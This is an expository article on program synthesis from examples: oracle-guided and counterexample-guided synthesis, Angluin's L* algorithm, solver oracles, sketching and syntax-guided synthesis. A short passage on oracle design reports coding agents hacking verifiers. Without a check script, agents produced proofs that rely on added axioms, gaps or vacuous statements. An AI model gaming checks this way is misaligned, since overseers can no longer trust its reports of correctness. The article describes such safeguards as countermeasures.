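# Formal synthesis from examples: how programs and specifications are learned with guarantees, and what this offers verified AI

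## Programs, specifications and examples

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program must do. In the strict sense, that statement is a *formal specification*, a mathematical account of which behaviours are correct, and the program must provably satisfy it on every input. Verification is the related task of checking whether an existing program is correct.

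A specification for the maximum of two integers $x$ and $y$ requires an output $z$ such that $z \ge x$, $z \ge y$, and either $z = x$ or $z = y$. These conditions determine the output for every pair of inputs without giving a procedure for computing it.

One way to get a program from a specification is *deductive synthesis*, which extracts the program from a proof. In *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1980) treated synthesis as the task of proving that an acceptable output exists for every input. In *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1992) explain that the proof must be constructive enough to indicate a method for finding that output. For the maximum of $x$ and $y$, the proof has two cases. If $x < y$, the output $z = y$ meets all the conditions; otherwise, $z = x$ does. The resulting program returns $y$ if $x < y$ and $x$ otherwise.

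*Inductive synthesis* generalizes from examples. Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two inputs $(x, y)$, and we have two examples: (2, 5) gives 5 and (1, 4) gives 4. The program "return $y$" fits both. A third example, in which (7, 3) gives 7, rules it out, but "if $x < 5$ return $y$, else return $x$" fits all three and is still wrong, because it returns 0 on (1, 0). More examples could rule out this program too, but Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that give different outputs on other inputs.

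### Verifiers, solvers and soundness

Examples therefore need a supplement, which in formal work is usually a *verifier*. A verifier takes a candidate program and a specification and either confirms that the program satisfies the specification or reports a failure, typically with an input that shows it. Many verifiers use a solver for the hard part of this check. A *SAT solver* decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a Boolean formula. For "(a or b) and not a", it finds the solution a false, b true. An *SMT solver* does the same for formulas about numbers, bit strings and other data. For example, it can find that the integer 4 satisfies "$n > 3$ and $n < 5$" and that no integer satisfies "$n > 3$ and $n < 4$".

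To check a program for the maximum, the verifier uses the solver to search for integers $x$ and $y$ on which the output breaks one of the conditions. For the program with the stray 5, (1, 0) is such a pair. For the correct program no such pair exists, and the solver can prove this by reasoning about all integers at once. Testing cannot cover all integers, and even 32-bit integers give $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion tests a second.

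*Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness for verifiers and synthesizers. A verifier is *sound* if it answers "yes" only when the system has the property, and *complete* if it answers "no" whenever the property fails. A synthesizer is sound if every program it outputs satisfies the specification, and complete if it outputs a correct program whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a synthesizer that never outputs anything is sound.

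Checking a program is also easier than synthesizing one. Checking means looking for an input that breaks a given program, while synthesis means finding a program that works for all inputs. Combining "there is a program" with "for all inputs" makes synthesis formally harder. Seshia notes that for loop-free programs over bit strings, a SAT solver can do the checking, but synthesis calls for a formula with both kinds of quantifier. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis takes advantage of this difference by alternating between guessing a program and checking it.

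### A short history

Formal synthesis from examples draws on work from different fields. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked which classes of formal languages a learner can identify from a stream of example strings. Manna and Waldinger's deductive framework followed in 1980. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to learn a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects strings) by asking whether it accepts particular strings and whether the current guess is correct. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues combined learning with verification in their 2006 work on sketching, in which a programmer writes a program with holes and solvers fill them. In 2010 Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani, Sanjit Seshia and Ashish Tiwari assembled programs from a library of components, querying an oracle where a full specification was missing or impractical to check. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via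 Inductive Learning* (2015), Jha and Seshia defined the general problem, which they called formal inductive synthesis. They also defined a family of solutions, oracle-guided inductive synthesis, which includes Angluin's method, the counterexample-guided method behind sketching and the component-based method. The journal version appeared under the same title in *Acta Informatica* (Jha and Seshia, 2017).

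### The problem, stated exactly

Jha and Seshia consider only what a program does, not how it is written. Their *domain of examples* $E$ contains every possible behaviour, such as an input paired with an output. A *concept* is a subset of $E$ that contains all the behaviours of one program. The learner, the part of the synthesizer that proposes programs, searches a set of candidates called the *concept class* $\mathscr{C}$.

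A puzzle from the lecture *Formal Inductive Synthesis* (Seshia, 2016) shows the difference between a program's text and its behaviour. The task is to compute the maximum of two 32-bit integers without a conditional statement. One solution takes the bitwise exclusive-or of $x$ and $y$, masks it with all ones if $x < y$ (which keeps it) or all zeros otherwise (which sets it to zero), and then applies exclusive-or with $x$. The result is $y$ if $x < y$, and $x$ if not. The code looks nothing like the program from the two-case proof, but on 32-bit integers the two are the same concept.

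Programs that take one bit and return one bit are few enough to write out in full. The domain has four behaviours, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with the input first. Let the concept class contain the four programs that give exactly one output for each input, and consider three possible specifications:

| Program | Behaviours | Output at least the input | Output equal to the input | Output independent of the input |
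|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | (0,0), (1,1) | correct | correct | wrong |
| Flip | (0,1), (1,0) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Always 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Always 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | correct | wrong | correct |

Jha and Seshia define a specification $\Phi$ as the set of correct concepts, so each of the last three columns describes a specification. A *positive example* is a behaviour that belongs to at least one correct concept, and a *negative example* is one that belongs to none. If the specification requires the output to be at least the input, (1,0) is the only negative example. This specification is *partial* because more than one program satisfies it. The specification "output equal to the input" is *complete*, since only Copy satisfies it.

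Researchers in formal methods usually define a specification as a set of allowed behaviours, which is enough for most properties. The last column shows an exception. "Always 0" and "Always 1" are both acceptable, and together they exhibit all four behaviours, so any set of allowed behaviours that admits both must admit every program, including Copy and Flip. Showing that Copy is wrong requires comparing its outputs on two inputs. Jha and Seshia chose the more general definition because some security policies also require such comparisons, for example the rule that a public output must not depend on a secret input.

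The full problem also includes an *oracle*, which answers the learner's queries and may be a solver, a verifier, a running program or a person. The *oracle interface* $\mathscr{O}$ defines which types of query the learner may make and what type of response each receives. An instance of **formal inductive synthesis** is a tuple $\langle \mathscr{C}, E, \Phi, \mathscr{O} \rangle$. The task is to find a concept in $\mathscr{C}$ that satisfies $\Phi$, given only $\mathscr{C}$ and $\mathscr{O}$, so the learner can access the examples and the specification only through the interface.

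This restriction can determine whether the learner succeeds. For the earlier one-bit specification "output independent of the input", an oracle that only labels single behaviours as positive or negative will label all of them positive, so the learner gains no information. If the learner can instead propose a whole program and be told whether it is correct, it needs at most three proposals, because only two of the four programs are wrong. The definition also allows a specification that nobody has written down, as when the oracle is a user who recognizes the right output on sight.

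That case is common because complete specifications are hard to write, even for experts. Seshia observes that writing one can take more effort than creating the design by hand. A partial specification is harmless if every program that satisfies it would be acceptable. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fails this condition. Its specification for the maximum of a list requires only that the output be non-negative. A program that returns 0 on the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it, and a sound verifier will accept the program.

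Omissions from a specification can also be less obvious. In *AxDafny* (2026), AI agents used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to write verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. After translation into Python, only 6 of the 52 passed the original tests. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The specifications constrained the output but not the running time, though translation may account for some of the slowness.

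### How this differs from machine learning

Machine learning also finds concepts from observations, and in 2015 Jha and Seshia drew four distinctions between it and formal synthesis. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, now routinely write programs, and some of the distinctions hold better than others today.

The difference in concept classes no longer holds. On their account, machine learning tended to work with specialized classes such as half-spaces, decision trees and neural networks of specific forms, whereas synthesis aimed at general programs, with limits imposed mainly to keep the search tractable. Today the learned model often covers the wider class. Chan and Cotterell use a language model as a prior over all programs expressible in Python, assigning them probabilities before any queries are made. Earlier systems for learning programs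 from examples mostly searched small, hand-designed languages.

Jha and Seshia wrote that synthesizers tend to use general-purpose solvers as learners, whereas machine learning has an algorithm for each class. This distinction still partly holds. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested how far a language model can replace the solver. They gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem and checked its answer with a symbolic verifier. On 148 problems that supply a logical specification and a grammar of permitted programs, GPT-5 solved 143 and the solver cvc5 solved 137. On 433 problems that ask for a finite-state machine obeying rules about its behaviour over time, the specialized tool ltlsynt produced 396 solutions and GPT-5 produced 229 in the better of two output formats. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may have narrowed the second gap.

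The method behind solver-based tools still guarantees that their solutions are correct. The model checker ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions, but Egolf and colleagues could count those as correct because the tool's construction ensures it. An unchecked answer from GPT-5 has no such guarantee. In other arrangements, a solver does the searching instead of the language model. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) studies models that translate a problem into a formal program, which a solver then executes.

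Exactness is the distinction that holds best, provided a formal specification exists. Synthesis assumes correct labels and wants a concept that satisfies the specification outright; machine learning tolerates noise and some error. (Jha and Seshia describe exact learning as agreement with all positive and no negative examples. That fits a complete specification. Under a partial one it can be impossible: when the output need only be at least the input, (0,0) and (0,1) are both positive, and no program in the table has both.)

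Having a program as the hypothesis does not by itself make learning exact. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) takes over the propose-and-verify routine from synthesis but selects the final program by its error on held-out data. Chan and Cotterell work without a formal specification too, and since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree on all inputs, they settle for agreement on a random sample of $N$ inputs. If a program $f$ with prior probability $p^0(f)$ agrees with the target on the whole sample, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error rate is at most

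$$\frac{\ln(1/p^0(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For a program with prior probability one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 1.8%. It covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, whereas a proof covers every input and assumes no distribution. The bound applies to the algorithm's answer only if the algorithm has settled on a program that matches the target on the sample.

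Language models can meet the exact standard when something else checks their work, because the exactness comes from the specification and the checker, whatever kind of learner proposes the program. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents build a program and its proof together, with the proof assistant Rocq checking each step. Their system produced verified implementations for all seven specifications of distributed data stores, while ordinary coding agents with the same prompt and budget did so for two.

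A verifier's guarantee covers only the properties it has to prove. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing pipeline for generating verified Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted samples contained no condition on the output. Dafny had proved other things about them, such as termination, so the 99.1% acceptance rate is a poor measure of correctness. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric more than the pipeline, whose sample prompt also contains no condition on the output.

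The remaining distinction concerns the oracle. Jha and Seshia wrote that oracles are rare in machine learning, and that those that occur are black boxes that come with the problem, whereas in formal synthesis the oracle's design is part of the solution. This contrast has weakened, since work like Chan and Cotterell's also chooses its queries with care. But the oracle's design matters more than it did in 2015, because a capable learner may satisfy a checker in ways its designers never intended. In *ReaComp* (2026), a coding agent writes a symbolic synthesizer and can read the verifier's code but cannot change it, to keep it from hacking the verifier. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of a precaution of this kind, a fixed script that checks each finished proof for unproved assumptions and trivial results. With the script, 20 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof and one did not finish.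 Without it, 7 proofs were genuine, 9 relied on gaps or added axioms, and 5 were vacuous.

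## Oracles and the queries they answer

An oracle-guided inductive synthesis (OGIS) procedure has two parts, a learner and an oracle, which exchange queries and responses. Let $\mathbf{Q}$ be the set of queries, $\mathbf{R}$ the set of responses and $\mathbf{D}^*$ the set of finite dialogues that the oracle interface allows. Jha and Seshia define the procedure as a pair $\langle \mathbf{O}, \mathbf{L} \rangle$, where

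$$\mathbf{L} : \mathbf{D}^* \to \mathbf{Q} \times \mathscr{C} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{O} : \mathbf{D}^* \times \mathbf{Q} \to \mathbf{R}.$$

Based on the dialogue so far, the learner outputs its current candidate and its next query, and the oracle answers the query. The procedure solves the problem along a particular dialogue if, from some point on, the learner always outputs the same candidate and that candidate satisfies the specification.

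The learner and the oracle may both have choices to make, such as which of several counterexamples the oracle returns. Jha and Seshia set a weak requirement, counting a problem as solved if at least one possible dialogue succeeds. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, requires a learner to succeed whatever counterexample it receives. The stronger requirement is the useful one in practice, because a solver's internal heuristics determine which counterexample it finds.

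### What a learner can ask

Jha and Seshia list seven common types of query. The examples below use the one-bit programs from the previous section and the specification that the output must be at least the input, which only Copy and Always 1 satisfy.

| Query | The learner supplies | The oracle returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | a behaviour | its label, positive or negative | (0,1): positive |
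| Positive witness | nothing | a positive example, if one exists | (1,1) |
| Negative witness | nothing | a negative example, if one exists | (1,0) |
| Counterexample | a candidate | a counterexample, if the oracle finds one | Flip: (1,0), or no answer |
| Correctness | a candidate | "yes", or "no" with a counterexample | Copy: yes; Flip: no, (1,0) |
| Crafted correctness | a candidate and a specification of the learner's own making | the same as for correctness | Always 0 with "output independent of the input": yes |
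| Distinguishing input | a candidate and some examples that it fits | another program that fits them and a behaviour that only one of the two has, or "no" if there is no such program | Copy and (1,1): Always 1, with (0,0) |

The counterexample query and the correctness query are similar but support different conclusions. Suppose an oracle looks for counterexamples by running each candidate only on the input 0. It will find no counterexample to Flip, which returns 1 on that input, even though Flip is incorrect. Finding no counterexample therefore doesn't prove that a candidate is correct, whereas a "yes" to a correctness query does, because that oracle must return a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong. Jha and Seshia include the weaker counterexample query because for some specifications no algorithm can decide correctness, though any counterexample found is still genuine. Counterexample-guided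 synthesis can use either query, and its guarantee depends on which one it uses.

The correctness query has two special forms. If only one concept is correct, it becomes an *equivalence query*, and the counterexample is a behaviour that belongs to exactly one of the candidate and the target. If several concepts are correct, the learner can use a *subsumption query*, whose counterexample is a negative example that the candidate exhibits.

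Neither form covers specifications like "output independent of the input", for which no single behaviour is negative. The general definition lets the oracle refute Copy with (0,1), a behaviour that Copy lacks and Always 1 has. But Always 0 is correct and also lacks (0,1), so a learner that required this behaviour of every program would wrongly reject it.

The kinds of query permitted can also greatly change how many queries a learner needs. In one of Angluin's examples, the target is a single secret string of $n$ bits, and the concept class contains every set with exactly one such string. If the learner proposes a wrong string $x$, the oracle can return $x$ itself as the counterexample, which eliminates only $x$. In the worst case the learner needs $2^n - 1$ queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits, and adding membership queries doesn't reduce this number.

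If the learner may propose sets outside the concept class, it can propose the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string. This is an extreme case of a majority-vote strategy that Angluin describes for any finite class of $N$ concepts. The learner proposes the set of all examples that belong to more than half of the remaining concepts. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of those concepts, so about $\log_2 N$ queries are enough. But computing the majority vote is infeasible for most classes.

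### Learning an automaton with L*

Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, learns a finite automaton from membership and equivalence queries. For example, the target might be the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of each. The learner is given the alphabet but not the rule.

L\* records the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Two prefixes that lead to the same state of the target automaton must have identical rows, so prefixes with different rows lead to different states. The table also has a row for every prefix extended by one letter, which L\* uses to determine the transitions.

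Before it can build an automaton, the table has to meet two conditions:

- It is *closed* if the row of every one-letter extension already occurs among the rows of the prefixes. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that the table doesn't have.
- It is *consistent* if any two prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter follows both. Otherwise a single state would have two different transitions on one letter.

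L\* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. The empty string is in the language; "a" and "b" are not. The row of "a" is 0 and the only prefix has row 1, so the table is not closed and L\* adds "a" as a prefix. It queries "aa" (in) and "ab" (out), and the table is now closed and consistent. The first conjecture has two states, one for each distinct row. If the rule had concerned only the a's, L\* would have conjectured the right automaton at this stage and finished.

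Here the conjecture is wrong, and the equivalence query returns "bb", which the automaton rejects. L\* adds "bb" and its prefix "b" to the table. The prefixes "a" and "b" both have row 0, but "aa" is in the language and "ba" is not, so the table is inconsistent. L\* adds the suffix "a", which separates them, and conjectures an automaton with three states. This one wrongly accepts "bab". After L\* adds "ba" and "bab", the prefixes "b" and "ba" have equal rows, but "bb" is in the language and "bab" is not. The suffix "b" separates them:

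| Prefix | Alone | Followed by a | Followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | both even |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | a's odd |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | b's odd |
| bb | 1 | 0 | 0 | both even |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 0 | both odd |
| bab | 0 | 1 | 0 | a's odd |

The one-letter extensions that are not already prefixes repeat these four patterns, so the third conjecture has four states, and it is correct. The whole run takes 27 different membership queries and 3 equivalence queries. The two counterexamples come from a run in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026). Mascherbauer and Aichernig implemented L\* and proved its properties in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

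The number of queries stays small because every wrong conjecture produces progress. Each conjecture is the smallest automaton that agrees with the table, and no different automaton of the same size does. The next conjecture agrees with the old table as well and differs from its predecessor on the counterexample, so it must have more states. It can never have more than the target, since different rows mean different target states. Reid and Cao (2023), in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, work out the resulting bounds. For a smallest target automaton with $n$ states, an alphabet of $k$ letters and counterexamples of length at most $m$, L\* makes at most $n - 1$ wrong conjectures, and its table has at most

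$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

entries. In the example $n = 4$, $k = 2$ and $m = 3$, so the bounds are 3 wrong conjectures and 156 entries, against the 2 wrong conjectures and 27 membership queries of the actual run.

The learner needs counterexamples to be this efficient. Angluin shows that if the oracle answers equivalence queries with just "yes" or "no", a learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries to find an automaton with only $n + 2$ states. The target in that proof is again a single secret string.

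### Replacing the equivalence query by sampling

Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer an equivalence query, and proposed that the learner instead test its conjecture on random, correctly labelled examples. If the conjecture disagrees with an example, the learner uses that example as a counterexample. If it agrees with all of them, the learner proceeds as if the oracle had said "yes". The number of samples rises slightly with each successive test, to keep the total risk of accepting a bad conjecture below a chosen $\delta$.

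The guarantee becomes *probably approximately correct*. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the final automaton disagrees with the target on strings whose total probability is at most $\varepsilon$, under the distribution that supplied the samples. This guarantee can be weak. For the secret string, Angluin gives a learner whose number of samples grows only linearly in $n$. If the secret string is among the samples, the learner outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs any string that hasn't appeared. That guess is usually wrong, but it still meets the criterion because both the guess and the secret string are rare.

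Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that if the target language is regular (some finite automaton recognizes it) and every counterexample is genuine, L\* terminates with an automaton no larger than the smallest correct one. To prove that the automaton is correct, they must also assume that the oracle never accepts a wrong conjecture. Their own oracle doesn't meet this condition, because it tests only 500 random ten-letter words and their prefixes for each equivalence query and so can't detect an error that appears only in longer words. They could establish correctness after their run because the result was the same size as a four-state automaton they already had for the language, but someone learning an unknown system would have no such automaton to compare with.

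### Choosing an oracle

The oracle determines which queries get a trustworthy answer. An SMT solver can answer correctness queries and crafted correctness queries with a proof, but only if both the program and the specification are expressed as formulas it can handle.

A learner can get answers to membership queries from a program whose code is unavailable, because it only has to run the program. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learner answers membership queries by testing the system and approximates equivalence queries with systematic testing. The labels are reliable, but equivalence is only approximated, so the learner has no proof that its final model is correct.

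A simulator has the same weakness, and how much it matters depends on the task. *CEDAR* (2026) learns automata as skills for agents in the video game Minecraft. A language model judges whether sequences of events are acceptable, and running the automaton in the game supplies counterexamples. To measure how well the game exposes errors, the developers damaged correct automata for obtaining 16 items. The simulation exposed the damage 93.6% of the time on average. It always did so for coal and iron ore, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore, so a run without errors is weak evidence that an automaton for emerald ore is correct.

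A person can also answer membership queries, but only about examples they can interpret. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumours, where a learner would have to generate a realistic image to ask about a single case. It may be more practical there to ask about whole classes of cases in a higher-level description language.

### Solvers that call outside oracles

A designer may want to use several of these oracles at once. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, give a general method for doing so, in which a solver can call outside programs while it works. Each oracle interface defines how to turn a response into logical formulas, which can be assumptions or constraints. An *assumption* records a fact about the oracle, such as "isPrime(9) is false". A *constraint*, such as "$f(7)$ must be 12", restricts the program being synthesized.

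In one of their examples, the task is to find three primes whose product is 76. The solver starts with no information about isPrime, so it may propose 1, 1 and 76. The procedure then calls the oracle, a primality-testing program, on these values, finds that 1 is not prime, adds this as an assumption and runs the solver again. Eventually the solver proposes 2, 2 and 19, and the oracle confirms that all three are prime. If at any stage the solver finds no solution even when it can choose the oracle's answers on untried inputs, no solution exists. The procedure always terminates if the underlying theory is decidable and the oracle has finitely many possible inputs. With arbitrary integers as inputs, it may run forever.

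Synthesis uses this procedure as its verifier. For each candidate program, the solver looks for an input that violates the specification, calling oracles as needed. If it proves that no such input exists, the candidate is a solution. Otherwise the input becomes a new constraint, and further oracles may add others. Polgreen and colleagues show that the common query types fit this scheme, including one for loop invariants (conditions that remain true each time a loop repeats). For that query, the oracle returns a pair of states, and any invariant that contains the first must also contain the second.

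They built a prototype called Delphi and compared it with the solver CVC4, allowing ten minutes per problem:

| Problems | Total | Solved by Delphi with oracles | Solved by CVC4 without oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming one image into another | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Puzzles about prime, square and triangle numbers | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Stable controllers | 112 | 104 | 16 |
| Safe controllers | 112 | 31 | 0 |
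| Programs from input-output examples | 150 | 148 | 150 |

Delphi used CVC4 internally in these tests, so the gains come from the oracles rather than a better solver. In the image problems, for example, the specification without an oracle has one equation per pixel, up to 65,536 of them. Delphi's oracle compiles each candidate, runs it on the original image and returns the correct values for some of the pixels that came out wrong. These values become constraints, and a few are usually enough. An oracle only adds overhead when the specification is already easy to write as a formula, as in the last row. Some of the controller problems have no solution, so 31 out of 112 is not necessarily a poor score.

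The guarantee depends on the oracles' answers being correct. For the stability problems, Delphi relies on a numerical library instead of reasoning about the nonlinear arithmetic. Its soundness theorem assumes that the library's answers about stability are correct, so a rounding error in the library could lead Delphi to report an unstable controller as proved stable.

### When the oracle is wrong

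Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly. A single wrong answer can prevent L\* from terminating. Suppose the target is the set of strings with an even number of a's, and the membership oracle always answers incorrectly that "aa" is not in the language. Every automaton that L\* builds agrees with its table, so every conjecture rejects "aa". A correct equivalence oracle can return "aa" as a counterexample each time, so the learner never finishes.

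Contradictory answers cause a different problem. Polgreen and colleagues guarantee their results only for oracles that always return the same output for the same input. Otherwise two answers could contradict each other, which would make the assumptions impossible to satisfy and the problem, by their definitions, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable. A contradiction can at least alert the user, while an oracle that consistently returns "prime" for 9 gives no such warning.

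A learner can tolerate random errors more easily if it aims only for an approximately correct answer. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Khmelnitsky (2022) corrupted automata in several ways and ran the sampling version of L\* on them to see whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the corrupted device was. The algorithm did well when the corruption was random, for instance when the device reversed its answer on each word with a small probability. It did poorly when the corruption was structured, for instance when the device combined its answer with that of a machine that counts.

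Developers now use language models as membership oracles because the models can judge examples against instructions in ordinary English. *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (2024) treats them as oracles with *persistent* random errors, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer, so asking again and taking a majority does not help. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez assume the same kind of error in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. They present an algorithm, CAPAL, that estimates the error rate as it runs and needs substantially fewer membership queries in practice. They also prove that it converges, provided the equivalence oracle is perfect.

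That condition is hard to meet. In *CEDAR*'s experiments, a simulator corrected the language model's judgments but missed about half of the planted errors for emerald ore. A language model that misreads an instruction is also likely to make the same kind of mistake on every related example, which resembles Khmelnitsky's structured corruption more than random noise. People can mislead a learner too. *CEDAR* used between four and eight counterexamples from people for three standing instructions, such as mining only at night, and warns that incorrect counterexamples would redefine the target and the system would learn the wrong automaton.

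## Synthesis guided by counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses one type of query, the correctness query. Whenever the verifier finds an input on which the learner's program fails, the learner looks for a program that handles that input too.

Let $\sigma(P, x)$ be a formula that is true when the program $P$ behaves correctly on the input $x$. The synthesizer has to find a $P$ that makes the following statement true:

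$$\exists P \;\, \forall x \;\, \sigma(P, x)$$

In words, there is a program such that for all inputs the specification holds. This combination of "there is" and "for all" is what makes synthesis harder than checking, and CEGIS avoids it by asking two easier questions:

$$\text{Learner: } \exists P \;\, \sigma(P, x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \sigma(P, x_k) \qquad\quad \text{Verifier: } \exists x \;\, \neg\sigma(P^*, x)$$

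The learner's question mentions only particular inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and the verifier's mentions only one particular candidate $P^*$. The loop alternates between them:

1. Start with a small set of inputs, such as one random input.
2. The learner searches for a program that is correct on every input in the set. If there is none, stop and report failure.
3. The verifier searches for an input on which this program fails. If there is none, stop and output the program.
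4. Otherwise, add the failing input to the set and go back to step 2.

The $x$ in these formulas can also stand for several inputs at once, as specifications like "output independent of the input" require.

### A run on 4-bit numbers

Suppose the task is to clear the rightmost 1 of a 4-bit number, so that 6 (0110 in binary) becomes 4 (0100) and 0 stays 0. The programmer suspects that the answer has the form $x$ AND $(x + h)$ but doesn't know the constant $h$. AND keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers. Addition is modulo 16, so there are 16 candidates for $h$.

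Let the first example be $x = 6$, with the required output 4. Then $6 + h$ must have a 1 in the fours place and a 0 in the twos place. Its other two bits don't matter, because 6 has zeros there. So $6 + h$ is 4, 5, 12 or 13, and $h$ is 14, 15, 6 or 7. If the learner always tries the smallest remaining value, the run can go like this:

| Input added | Required output | Remaining values of $h$ | Candidate | Verifier's answer |
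|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6, 7, 14, 15 | 6 | wrong on 1: returns 1, not 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7, 15 | 7 | wrong on 8: returns 8, not 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 15 | correct on all inputs |

Three examples are enough to choose among the 16 candidates. The chosen candidate, 15, equals −1 modulo 16, so the program is $x$ AND $(x - 1)$. Subtracting 1 turns the rightmost 1 into a 0 and any zeros to its right into 1s, which AND then clears. The candidate 7 is correct on every input from 0 to 7 and wrong on every input from 8 to 15, so someone who tested only inputs up to 7 would have accepted it.

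The length of the run depends on which counterexamples the verifier chooses. If the verifier had refuted 6 with the input 9 instead of 1, only the candidate 15 would have remained. Starting with $x = 15$ would have determined $h$ from a single example, because all bits of 15 are 1 and AND with it leaves the other operand unchanged.

### Why the loop terminates

Suppose the class contains $N$ programs, the learner and the verifier always finish, and the verifier is sound and returns only genuine counterexamples. When the verifier refutes a program $P$ with an input $x$, $\sigma(P, x)$ is false. From then on the learner proposes only programs that are correct on $x$, so it can't propose $P$ again. Every call to the verifier therefore either ends the loop or removes at least one candidate, so there are at most $N$ calls.

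A correct program works on every input, so no counterexample removes it. If the learner runs out of candidates, the restricted class contains no correct program, though one may exist outside it. Seshia uses the term *structure hypothesis* for the assumption that if any correct program exists, the restricted class contains one.

The number of possible inputs also bounds the number of iterations, because each new candidate is correct on all earlier counterexamples and so the verifier never returns the same one twice. Both bounds are usually far too large to be useful, since a single unknown 32-bit constant gives over four billion candidates. Practical runs are much shorter because most counterexamples rule out many candidates at once.

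The argument also requires the learner to account for every earlier counterexample. Egolf and colleagues ran the language model Qwen in a loop with a verifier but deliberately gave it no feedback, and it often repeated the same wrong solution many times.

### Sketching

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built this loop from two SAT solvers. The programmer writes a simple but slow program as the specification, and a *sketch*, a fast program with holes in the difficult places. Each hole, written ??, stands for an unknown constant. The compiler translates both programs into Boolean functions and looks for constants that make them agree on all inputs.

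Holes can also stand for more than isolated numbers. To count the 1s in a 16-bit word, for example, the sketch repeats the line

`x = (x & ??) + ((x >> ??) & ??)`

an unknown number of times. It adds one masked copy of the word to another that it has shifted to the right, but leaves open the masks, the shifts and the number of rounds. The synthesizer found a four-round solution with shifts of 1, 2, 8 and 4. The textbook version shifts by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and is equally fast.

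This took almost 27 minutes on a computer of the time, nearly all of it in the learner. Solar-Lezama and colleagues then measured how much time the programmer could save by specifying more of the solution:

| What the programmer specifies | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 31 | 1,594 |
| The number of rounds | 32 | 319 |
| That both masks in a round are equal | 16 | 178 |
| That the shift starts at 1 and is multiplied by an unknown number each round | 29 | 22 |
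| The number of rounds, all shifts, and that both masks are equal | 10 | 2.6 |

Partial information about the shifts made the search over 70 times faster but hardly changed the number of iterations. So the number of counterexamples is a poor predictor of running time, because finding a program that fits 30 examples can be easy or very hard.

Their largest test was AES, a standard encryption cipher. The sketch replaced most of the arithmetic in each round with table lookups and left the 32,768 bits in the tables as a hole. The loop needed 655 iterations, since each input uses only 16 of the 1,024 table entries. Here verification took longer than learning, at 66 minutes against 13. The finished code ran less than 10% slower than a hand-optimized version from the OpenSSL library and about 900 times faster than the specification.

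The method applies to *finite* programs, which have inputs of bounded size and always stop after a bounded number of steps. A proof covers only the size that the programmer chose. For example, Solar-Lezama and colleagues used a small fixed size when they sketched Karatsuba's algorithm for multiplying large integers. They state that the result works at every size, but the synthesizer proves it only for the size they used.

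### Syntax-guided synthesis

A sketch determines most of the program's text. In *syntax-guided synthesis* (SyGuS), the user instead supplies a grammar for the permitted expressions, which may generate infinitely many of them. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) defined the problem so that researchers could compare solvers on the same benchmarks. An instance consists of a background theory such as integer arithmetic, a function $f$ to synthesize, a formula that $f$ must satisfy for all values of its variables, and the grammar. The grammar can also impose requirements unrelated to correctness, such as that a program for multiplying two-by-two matrices use only seven multiplications.

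In one of their runs, the task is to find the maximum of two integers, and the grammar allows addition, subtraction, comparisons, conditionals and the constants 0 and 1. The learner tries expressions in order of size:

| Candidate | Counterexample $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|
| $x$ | (0, 1) |
| $y$ | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) |
| $x + y$ | (1, 1) |
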